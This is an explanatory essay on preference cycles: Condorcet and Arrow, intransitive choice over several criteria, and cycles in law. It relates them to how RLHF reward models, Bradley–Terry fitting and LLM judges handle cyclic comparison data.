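# Legitimate preference cycles and the cost of training them out of AI systems

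## What a preference cycle is and where AI training meets one

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard decision theory treats such cycles as errors. AI developers encounter them because they train language models on large collections of comparisons between pairs of responses, and these comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. Much of current training either assumes a consistent ranking or filters the data to produce one. Whether this corrects a mistake or discards preferences people meant to express depends on what caused the cycle.

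### Preferences and numbers

A preference is a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) attributes preferences to both individuals and collectives. This distinction matters because a group can have a cycle that none of its members has. Someone weakly prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B. They strictly prefer A if they also do not find B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other.

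Transitivity is the requirement that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It can fail mildly, as when a person prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. A cycle is the stronger failure, in which C comes out ahead of A. No assignment of numbers can reproduce it, and the proof takes two lines. Write r(A) for the number given to A, with higher numbers for preferred options:

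- If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C).
- The cycle also requires r(C) > r(A), which contradicts the line above.

The reverse also holds for any finite set of options. If a person can compare every pair (ties allowed) and the comparisons are transitive, then some set of numbers reproduces them all. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use this fact to test language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They imagine a model choosing among three military targets, where each strike would violate a different moral principle. Suppose the model rates A as worse than B, B as worse than C and C as worse than A. It might give a respectable justification for each verdict, but no scale of wrongness would fit all three. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the verdicts are not rational. Others would accept that no scale fits the verdicts but dispute that this makes them irrational.

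### Comparisons as training data

Developers collect comparisons because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single number, and trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pairwise preferences as one of the two dominant forms of supervision after pretraining when answers can't be checked automatically. The other is scoring against a written list of criteria.

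The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in this form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for a response that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. An annotator may therefore pick the lower-scored response quite often, but the underlying scores cannot form a cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this restriction applies to reward models of any kind, which can represent a set of preferences only if they are transitive.

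Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that read two responses to the same prompt and decide which is better. Because an LLM judge compares responses in pairs, its preferences can form a cycle. A reward model typically scores each response separately, so the preferences implied by its scores cannot.

### One population, three majorities

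Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and the annotators fall into three groups. Each annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of the responses.

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 35% | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 25% | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 65–35 | B, 75–25 | C, 60–40 |

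A 65% majority prefers A to B (the 40% and 25% groups), 75% prefer B to C (the 40% and 35% groups), and 60% prefer C to A (the 35% and 25% groups). This cycle in majority preference is called a Condorcet cycle. The majority margins, meaning the share on one side minus the share on the other, are 30, 50 and 20 points, so a few more annotators would be unlikely to overturn any of them. There is also no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, because every response loses to one of the other two.

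Each annotator's preferences are consistent. A different pair of groups makes up each majority, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the groups' preferences.

A single score for each option describes these people's preferences poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses such scores, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The odds of A over B are 65 to 35, or about 1.86, and the odds of B over C are 75 to 25, or 3. The formula therefore predicts odds of about 5.6 for A over C, a win rate of 85%, but the actual rate is 40%.

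### Where a cycle can come from

A developer cannot tell from the shares 65, 75 and 60 alone how they arose. If each annotator sees only one pair, the developer sees the counts but never the rankings in the table. A hundred identical annotators who each picked A over B with probability 0.65, B over C with probability 0.75 and C over A with probability 0.60 would produce much the same counts. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey take only the pairwise shares as input.

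The cycle could have four different causes. Several people may have different rankings, as in the table. One person may be weighing several criteria that favour different options in different pairs. An option's value may depend on what it is compared with, so that A has a different value beside B than beside C. Or noise or bias may have produced the cycle without any conflict of values.

*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) gives an early systematic list of situations in which a reflective person might reasonably keep a preference cycle while fully aware of it. It sorts the cases by whether comparison is part of the situation itself or only part of the rule the chooser adopts.

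In group choice, the cycle comes from the voting rule. A group could evaluate each option separately, but people have ethical and political reasons for wanting majority voting, which compares options in pairs. The same problem can arise for a person choosing alone. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice computer buyer who consults several magazines and follows the majority of them on each pair of models. The buyer's preferences can form a cycle even if every magazine ranks the models consistently.

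Choice over several criteria has the same structure, with criteria in place of voters. One example is a scholarship committee comparing three students, each with marks in only two of three subjects. X has an A in English and a B in maths. Y has a B in English and an A in history. Z has an A in maths and a B in history. Experiments have found that people give extra weight to a dimension on which they can compare both options directly. A committee with that habit favours X over Y on English, Y over Z on history, and Z over X on maths. The defence of this rule is that comparing marks directly is easier than working out what a mark in history is worth in marks of maths. That is a weaker defence than the one for majority voting. If saving effort is the only argument for the rule, the defence would be weaker still for a machine that can easily do the longer calculation.

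The remaining class is comparative choice, in which an option's worth depends on the one turned down. Runners' times can vary so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler who must back one of two runners should then bet in a cycle, because the likely winners of the three pairings form one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add a psychological version, in which regret over the forgone option makes a choice less worthwhile.

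They conclude that transitivity is a powerful requirement which other considerations sometimes override. By contrast, the AI paper *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* rules out individuals with cyclic preferences, on the ground that no one could align a system with such a person. It attributes cycles to groups, where three annotators are enough to produce one. Excluding cyclic individuals looks more like a modelling assumption than a finding about people.

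Two borderline cases in the 1988 paper bear on RLHF. In the first, a benevolent dictator wants to impose the programme that the subjects would have chosen collectively. Only one person decides, but the ethics are those of group choice, and majority rule is still appealing and still prone to cycles. In the second, a panel of doctors picks a treatment for one patient. Many people decide, but they serve one set of interests, so the decision should perhaps meet the standards for an individual. Standard reward modelling treats annotators like the doctors rather than the subjects. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. That is reasonable for a question about tax law, but much less so for one about how to treat an estranged parent, where the annotators may simply want different things.

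Bar-Hillel and Margalit deliberately leave out cycles caused by shifting tastes, limited attention or emotion. Such cycles can't be left out when working with AI data, because meaningless ones are easy to produce. If a coin flip decides each of the three pairs among responses A, B and C, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so chance alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Bias can produce one every time. A judge that always picks the response listed first will produce a cycle if it is shown A then B, B then C, and C then A, whatever the responses say.

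### Reports, verdicts and choices

Cycles can occur in people's reported preferences, an LLM judge's verdicts, or an AI agent's own choices. Their consequences differ, and evidence about one kind of cycle is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

Reports are what people mark or say when asked. The majorities in the running example are a group's cyclic reports, but individuals can give cyclic reports too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount a 1954 experiment in which the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction, whereas random error would have produced some cycles in the opposite direction. Since the reports are the only record of what the system's future users want, a cycle in them may be information about the wants that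 training is supposed to serve.

When an AI judge's preferences form a cycle, the first suspicion is that the judge is unreliable. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on how close the three were in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, close to the rate expected from coin flips. A low rate can also understate how widespread cycles are. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four judges compared summaries for coherence, yet across the criteria they tested, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so a single cycle makes up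 less than 2% of a document's triples.

These judges are old by now, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that LLM judges of 2026 hardly ever change a verdict when the two answers swap places. That removes one familiar source of spurious cycles. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, varied the wording, order and labels of their comparisons and still found cycles that random error around one ranking could not explain. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one open-weight model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a single model can behave as if it held several consistent rankings and drew on a different one each time. If so, a judge's cycle may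 arise as a Condorcet cycle does, from combining several consistent rankings.

An agent's own choices are those that have consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 language models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, models with higher general capability had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). *Utility Engineering* (2025) had already found fewer cycles in larger models' stated preferences. Part of the trend in Wang and colleagues' data arises because weaker models tend to favour one position on the page. They choose not to correct for this, arguing that an agent whose choices go in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That position is fair for actions, because someone who wants to exploit the agent through a series of trades (a money pump) need not care why it accepts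 them. It would be a bad position for people's reports, because the cause of a cycle in those reports determines whether it is worth keeping.

The older literature also distinguishes choices from preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that perhaps only choices, and not preferences, are ever cyclic, though they admit they have no way of establishing what a preference is apart from choice. The distinction is useful for AI because a developer can remove cycles from an agent's behaviour without deleting them from the data on human preferences.

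Still, a system that must answer the prompt has to choose a response, and a method that uses a single ranking has to break the cycle somewhere. In the running example, reversing any one of the three majorities would break it. Reversing C over A overrules 60% of annotators on that pair and leaves the ranking A, B, C. Reversing A over B overrules 65% and leaves B, C, A. Reversing B over C overrules 75% and leaves C, A, B. Each result is the ranking that one of the three groups already held, so choosing where to break the cycle also means choosing which group's ranking to keep. If the cycle was only noise, the choice matters little. If the cycle carries information, what is lost by removing it, and what is being decided?

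## Cycles from combining several people's preferences

The French mathematician Condorcet published the paradox of cyclic majorities in 1785. The smallest case has three voters, who rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scholars largely forgot the result until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950, as Barbaro and Kurella recount in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025).

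David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any choice of winner in each pair of options, some set of voters with complete, transitive rankings will produce exactly those majorities. His construction adds two voters for each pair. To make A beat B, the first voter ranks A, then B, then the other options in any order. The second ranks those other options in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both voters rank A above B, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, this gives six voters, two with each of the three rankings above.

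So no pattern of majorities by itself shows that any individual is inconsistent, though the sizes of the majorities sometimes do. Someone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so among such people the three majority shares add up to at most 200%. The running example reaches this limit exactly (65 + 75 + 60). If the shares had been 70, 75 and 65, for a total of 210%, at least 10% of the annotators would have had to be inconsistent.

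### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting cannot always supply a ranking, and Arrow asked whether any other aggregation rule could. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts any combination of complete, transitive rankings | Majority voting, used only where people's rankings are similar enough to avoid cycles |
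| Transitive result | The rule returns a complete, transitive ranking, with ties allowed | Majority voting on each pair, cycles included |
| Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the result | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever people prefer |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B | Borda scoring, and most other rules that always give a ranking |
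| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail | Copying one person's ranking |

One standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses Condorcet's three rankings. Call a set of people decisive if the result always follows them when they agree. The whole group is decisive by the Pareto condition. Take any decisive set with two or more members and split it into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the set ranks them B, C, A. The whole decisive set prefers A to B, so the result does too. If the result also puts A above C, it follows the first part against everyone else. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, which follows the second part against everyone else. Independence means that the part that prevailed will prevail on that pair wherever people rank the third option, and a further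 step extends this to every pair. One part is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, a result that D'Antoni proved for strict rankings and Livson and Prokopenko proved for rankings with ties.

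A developer who wants one ranking from many annotators has few ways to avoid cycles. The developer can't guarantee in advance that the annotators' rankings will be similar enough, and copying one annotator or ignoring them all defeats the purpose of asking. In practice, developers give up independence, the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how the annotators rank those two.

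Barbaro and Kurella give an example of the consequences. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With three options, Borda scoring gives two points for a first place and one for a second. For every hundred people, B gets 140 points and A gets 120, although a majority prefers A to B. Now suppose the 40% move C to last place and rank the options B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now wins by 160 to 140.

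Whether this is a flaw is disputed. Barbaro and Kurella note that placing C between B and A may indicate that the minority feels strongly about the difference between B and A. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), the political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that independence lacks an adequate justification and reports that almost all subjects in behavioural experiments reject it. He cites Dowding's *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006) for the contrary view. The objection to dropping independence has some force in AI training, where the third option is whatever other response the developer happened to sample.

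Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it doesn't apply to rules that use ratings on a common scale. Ratings contain information that rankings and pairwise comparisons lack, but adding them up assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

### How often majorities cycle

The usual theoretical benchmark treats all rankings as equally likely. With three voters and three options, the first voter can have any of the six rankings. A cycle occurs only if the second voter has one of the two rotations of that ranking and the third has the other. The chance of a cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6, which is 1/18 or about 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% with very many voters. More options raise it further. In simulations with 25 voters and ten options, almost half the elections have no Condorcet winner.

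Mackie says that cycles are most likely when all rankings are equally likely, and that after the slightest departure from this assumption, cycles become less likely as voters are added. The second claim is true of departures towards a population whose majority preferences are transitive. But rankings in the running example's population are not equally likely either, and a larger sample from it makes a cycle more likely.

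Real elections have very few cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted each person's ratings into a ranking. A cycle left one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011) and none of the 212 parliamentary elections without a Condorcet winner. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, majority preferences were cyclic in 5 of the 8,099 possible sets of three options.

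Cycles are also rare in actual elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and in all 328 Australian elections it examined. Both American cycles depended on small margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, the margins around the cycle were 225, 73 and 15 votes, so eight voters reversing their preference between the closest pair would have broken it. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the smallest margin was 46 votes.

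Black had offered one explanation for such results in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If B lies between A and C, nobody ranks B last, so anyone who prefers A to B ranks the options A, B, C. If A beats B, these people are a majority, so A also beats C and there is no cycle. The same argument rules out a cycle in which C beats B. In the running example, each response is some group's last choice, so no arrangement along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

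Real voters fit this pattern only roughly. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman proposed partial single-peakedness as an explanation for why few cycles are observed when theories predict many. The 2017 Dutch election shows how a rough fit can be enough to prevent a cycle. Among the survey's respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle. But only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that favors both reversals (GreenLeft, then VVD, then D66), while about 80% had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

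A group of annotators looks more like a small poll than a national election. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Not all of the other 26% had cycles, because small polls often produce ties. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted cycles in an earlier set of its non-political polls. He found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Results also vary by subject. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of its varied collection of ranking data, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities.

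Some cycles in small groups come from sampling. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes simulations that draw voters from a normal distribution, which cannot produce a cycle in an infinitely large population. Cycles appear more often when the simulation draws fewer voters. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) reports that, with ten candidates, cycles virtually disappear once the sample reaches 10,000 voters.

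### Cycles among a model's responses

When no pair is tied, a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair unless there is a Condorcet cycle, as Kaizhao Liu and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Without a cycle, one response must beat all the others. That response gets the highest score, the one that beats all the rest gets the next highest, and so on. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough to detect a cycle.

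This standard of representation is weak because the scores must match the direction of each majority but not its size. The Bradley–Terry model must also fit the sizes, so it can misrepresent majorities even when they contain no cycle.

Their other main result about cycles concerns frequency. At least three labellers each draw a ranking independently from the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A response takes first place with probability proportional to its weight, and the same kind of draw among the remaining responses fills each later place. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, then for n responses

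P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labellers and the limits on the weights. As the responses multiply, a cycle becomes almost certain. A simple calculation for three labellers and equal weights shows why. Divide the responses into separate sets of three. Each set has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44% with 30 responses and at least 90% with 120.

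Letting the number of responses grow is reasonable, since a language model can answer a prompt in endless ways. A single cycle among thousands of responses might be harmless if it involved only bad ones. But Liu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, the chance that any Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers, where n is the number of responses.

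The more serious difficulty is that the cycles in the theorem arise in small panels of labellers, not in the population as a whole. Under the Luce model, a labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. The population's majorities are therefore transitive whenever the weights differ, and a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent them perfectly. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew.

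Whether the theorem reveals a limit on reward models depends on whose preferences the model should represent. The three labellers' cycle is real if they are the people the system will serve, but it may only be a sampling effect if they are a sample standing in for millions of users, as in most RLHF.

A cycle that persists in large samples needs something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups of people with systematically different rankings. In a more relevant calculation, Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% gave cyclic majorities. That would be a fair estimate for annotators if every mixture were equally likely, but the election results suggest that real populations are far from random mixtures.

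Liu and colleagues report only simulations, so their results don't establish how often real annotators' combined preferences form cycles. Ordinary comparison data can't be used to measure this if each prompt has just two responses, because a cycle needs at least three. Very small panels also miss cycles. Three annotators drawn at random from the running example's population will show its cycle only 21% of the time (6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25), because any two who share a ranking outvote the third. Measuring the rate would require at least three responses per prompt and many annotators for every pair.

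Without such data, the best clue is probably whether the responses differ along a single dimension. If three answers to a medical question differ only in how cautious they are, most people's preferences will be close to single-peaked and a cycle is unlikely. But three answers about an estranged parent might differ in frankness, in sympathy and in whose side they take. In that case, the low rate of cycles in elections is much weaker evidence that a cycle is unlikely.

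### Arbitrary result or protection for minorities

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that majority cycles are one reason to deny that voting reveals a popular will. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* explains that he was arguing against the view that government policy ought to follow the will of the people. In Mackie's account of the argument, majorities can cycle, and then the outcome may depend on the order of the votes. People can also vote strategically, and different voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences. An observer who sees only the result therefore cannot tell what the voters wanted. Riker still valued elections as a way to remove officials.

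Todd and Volić's data support the step about voting rules in cases where a cycle exists. They compared four methods on the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. Three established methods agreed apart from ties, but their new method, BallotRank, chose the same winner as those three in only six of the elections. All four methods (BallotRank in its basic form) pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they can disagree only in elections without one.

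Mackie's reply is mostly empirical. In *Democracy Defended* (2003) he argues that cycles and manipulation are not frequent or harmful enough to undermine democracy, and he re-examines Riker's historical cases, including the 1846 vote in Congress on banning slavery in territory taken from Mexico, for which Riker had to reconstruct the legislators' preferences. Mackie also argues that although manipulation may go undetected in any one vote, it doesn't follow that it could go undetected in all of them.

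This is a good defence of elections, and Barbaro and Kurella's results have since strengthened it. It is a weaker defence of a ranking taken from annotators, because it depends on cycles being rare and nobody has shown that they are rare there. It also does not explain why one outcome of a real cycle would be less arbitrary than another.

Nicholas Miller took a more favourable view of cycles in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983). He observed that the preference patterns that pluralist political theory considers stabilising are essentially those that social choice theory associates with unstable majorities. In a society with many overlapping divisions, people who oppose each other on one question are allies on another. Such a society has a wide variety of rankings, which makes cycles more likely. But a cycle also means that any winning option could lose to some other option, so the losers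 have a reason to stay in the system and try again.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof of part of this argument. A permanent loser is someone the majority disagrees with on every pair of options. If there is such a person, the majority's ranking is the exact reverse of theirs, and since theirs is transitive, the majority's is too. A cycle therefore guarantees that nobody is a permanent loser. But a cycle isn't necessary for this, because with four or more options, the majority's preferences can be transitive even though everyone is on the winning side of some pair.

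Mackie objects that if cycles let any minority win eventually, they also let extreme outcomes win against the wishes of most people, which would cause more resentment than it relieved. Miller's answer was that strategic voting keeps outcomes near the centre, but Mackie replies that a minority far from the centre would then gain almost nothing from the cycle. Mackie adds that power can change hands without cycles, for instance because voters change their minds after a recession or a war.

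Miller himself doubted in 1992 that winning or losing particular pairs matters much politically, since people care mainly about the final choice. The same doubt applies to the running example. Each of the three groups of annotators agrees with the majority on two of the three pairs, so none is a permanent loser. But if the trained system always gives response A, the 35% who rank A last always get their least preferred answer. The protection Miller describes depends on the losers having another chance in later decisions. A legislature can reopen a question, but a model trained to give one answer will keep giving it until someone retrains it.

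## Cycles from weighing several criteria

One person who weighs several criteria can arrive at a cycle in the same way as a group of voters. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, gives the example of someone comparing three universities on three criteria:

| | Publications | Teaching | External impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

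If the criteria matter about equally, it is natural to prefer whichever of two universities is better on most of them. A is better than B on publications and impact, B is better than C on publications and teaching, and C is better than A on teaching and impact, so the preferences form a cycle. The three criteria rank the universities in the same way that Condorcet's three voters rank the candidates.

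The criteria can have unequal weights, and the cycle remains as long as any two of them together outweigh the third. The running example therefore also describes one person who gives the three criteria weights of 40%, 35% and 25% and, in each pair of options, prefers the one that wins on criteria with the greater total weight. This person ignores the size of the differences, so a narrow lead on publications counts as much as a large one.

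### People who choose this way

May (1954) tested whether people choose like this by asking students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. The partners' rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth rotated like the universities', so a student who always chose the partner who was better on most attributes would cycle in one particular direction. Of the 62 students, 17 cycled, all in that direction.

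All 17 cycles ran in the predicted direction. If each had been equally likely to run either way, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 131,000, so at least some of these students were choosing systematically. The number of cycles alone would not show this, because coin flips would have produced 15 or 16. The other 45 students gave transitive answers, which suggests that most people did not simply count attributes.

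May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment in which nearly three-quarters of the students had transitive preferences. Nurmi endorses May's more modest point that transitivity doesn't follow from defining preference by choice. Each comparison involves a different pair of options, so we can only find out whether someone's choices are transitive by observing them.

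The same structure can appear when money is the only thing at stake. Take three independent lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

A's prize is higher than B's in five of the nine possible pairings. B beats C in the same proportion of pairings, and so does C against A. Someone who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, describe this as the voting paradox arising within one individual and conclude that intransitive choices can be justified.

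Whether this rule is reasonable depends on what the chooser wants. All three lotteries pay $5 on average, so a person who cares only about average winnings should be indifferent between them. The rule makes more sense in a contest, where the aim is to beat whoever holds the other lottery. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) based lotteries on the same paradox and looked for cycles in people's choices. Their data appear to contradict both transitive theories of choice and the theory that people simply pick the lottery more likely to win.

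### Differences that do not add up

A cycle can arise even when the chooser considers the size of the differences. In *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, the philosopher Baumann (2005) imagines scientists judging three theories by explanatory power and simplicity. Theory D explains much more than E and is only slightly more complicated, so D is better. E is better than F for the same reason. But D is so much more complicated than F that this outweighs its explanatory advantage, so F is better than D.

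*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) gives an everyday example. Fred is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. Price aside, he likes saltimbocca most and pizza least. A $2 difference in price hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does.

| Fred's choice | Difference in taste | Difference in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
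| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The differences in taste add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6, but the differences in price do not. For Fred, two steps of $2 count for 0.002 in total, while one step of $4 counts for 0.799. No set of scores for the three prices could produce this pattern. The gap between the scores for $2 and $6 would have to equal the gap between $2 and $4 plus the gap between $4 and $6, even if each extra dollar mattered more than the one before. Baumann's "non-linearity" is therefore different from the familiar idea that the value of money changes with how much of it a person has.

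Counting the criteria on which each option wins is an extreme case of the same thing, because a lead of any size counts as one point. Two small leads in a row can add up to a large lead, but the large lead still counts as only one point.

Baumann accepts that reason requires transitive preferences when only one criterion matters, or when several matter and all of them are linear. For example, if Kurt judges fruit by taste alone, it is irrational for him to prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. When there are several criteria and at least one is not linear, Baumann argues that a cycle *may* be rational, in the weak sense of not being irrational.

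The numbers, which Baumann himself calls a theoretical fiction, make Fred's case look more convincing than it is. Fred cares about a $4 difference, and the two differences he treats as negligible add up to $4. Baumann replies that an option has value only in comparison with another, and that people can judge three options only by comparing them in pairs. But Fred knows all three prices, so while comparing saltimbocca with spaghetti, he can notice that he has already ignored one $2 increase.

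The scientists are in a better position than Fred because complexity has no agreed unit, so small increases in it don't visibly add up. Even so, Baumann finds it hard to think of a long-lasting cycle in the history of science, since new evidence tends to break such cycles.

### Cycles in law

The law also has to weigh considerations such as people's freedom to take risks with their own bodies and the right of others not to be harmed. In *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, Katz and Sandroni (2016) argue that any acceptable way of weighing such considerations produces cycles. In their model, a legal system specifies for each pair of options whether both are legal or only one is. A law-abiding citizen has a complete, transitive ranking of the options and chooses their favourite among the legal ones.

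Their Legal Cycling Theorem states that, when there are at least three options, a legal system is free of cycles if and only if it works like a single ranking. Such a system requires people to take the higher-ranked of any two options and gives them a free choice only when the two rank equally. Under any other system, some possible citizen with transitive preferences will make cyclic choices.

Katz and Sandroni illustrate the theorem with the defence of duress, which excuses a crime committed under threat of serious injury. A writer values a manuscript so much that they would suffer severe burns to save it from a fire, and the law lets them make that choice. If gangsters threaten to burn the writer for refusing to help rob a bank, the writer helps, and duress excuses the crime. But duress doesn't cover threats to property. If the gangsters threaten to destroy the manuscript instead, the writer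 must refuse and lose it. The writer therefore chooses burns over losing the manuscript, robbery over burns, and losing the manuscript over robbery.

The writer ranks robbery first, burns second and losing the manuscript last, so the writer's preferences are transitive. The cycle arises because the law lets the writer make the first two pairwise choices but dictates the third.

A single ranking would avoid cycles, but negligence law could then not depend on how much someone stands to gain by imposing a risk on others. People should generally be free to choose between options that affect only themselves, so a single ranking would have to rank all such options equally. Suppose one of these options is worth a million dollars to the chooser and another is worth one dollar, while a third option would spare a stranger some risk. Because the first two rank equally, a law that lets someone impose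 the risk for a million dollars must also let them impose it for one dollar.

Katz and Sandroni's second result, the Combination Theorem, is about legal systems that combine several doctrines. Even if each doctrine fits a single ranking wherever it applies, no method of combining them can guarantee a result without cycles if the system must follow the doctrines wherever all the applicable ones agree.

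The theorems show that cycles are possible, but the claim that they are rampant depends on the examples. A critic might say that suffering burns in a fire and suffering them at the hands of gangsters are different options, so the writer's choices don't form a cycle. Katz and Sandroni consider a similar objection to another of their examples, about a hiker who breaks into a mountain cabin. They reply that they could redesign the example to make the options identical, though this would make it more artificial.

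An AI assistant is in much the same position as the law-abiding citizen if it follows its users' wishes except where a rule forbids doing so. If what the rules permit depends on which other options are available, the assistant's choices can cycle even when each user's preferences are transitive.

A court that has to resolve a cycle needs a way to decide which rule to set aside. *Ranking Ranking Rules* (Medina, Naeh and Segal, 2013) proposes ranking the rules themselves. Suppose rule 1 puts A above B, rule 2 puts B above C, and rule 3 puts C above A. A judge who ranks the rules in the order 2, 1, 3 starts with B above C, adds A above B, and infers that A is above C. The judge then ignores rule 3, which contradicts this, and the result is A, B, C. If the judge ranks the rules in the order 2, 3, 1, the result is B, C, A.

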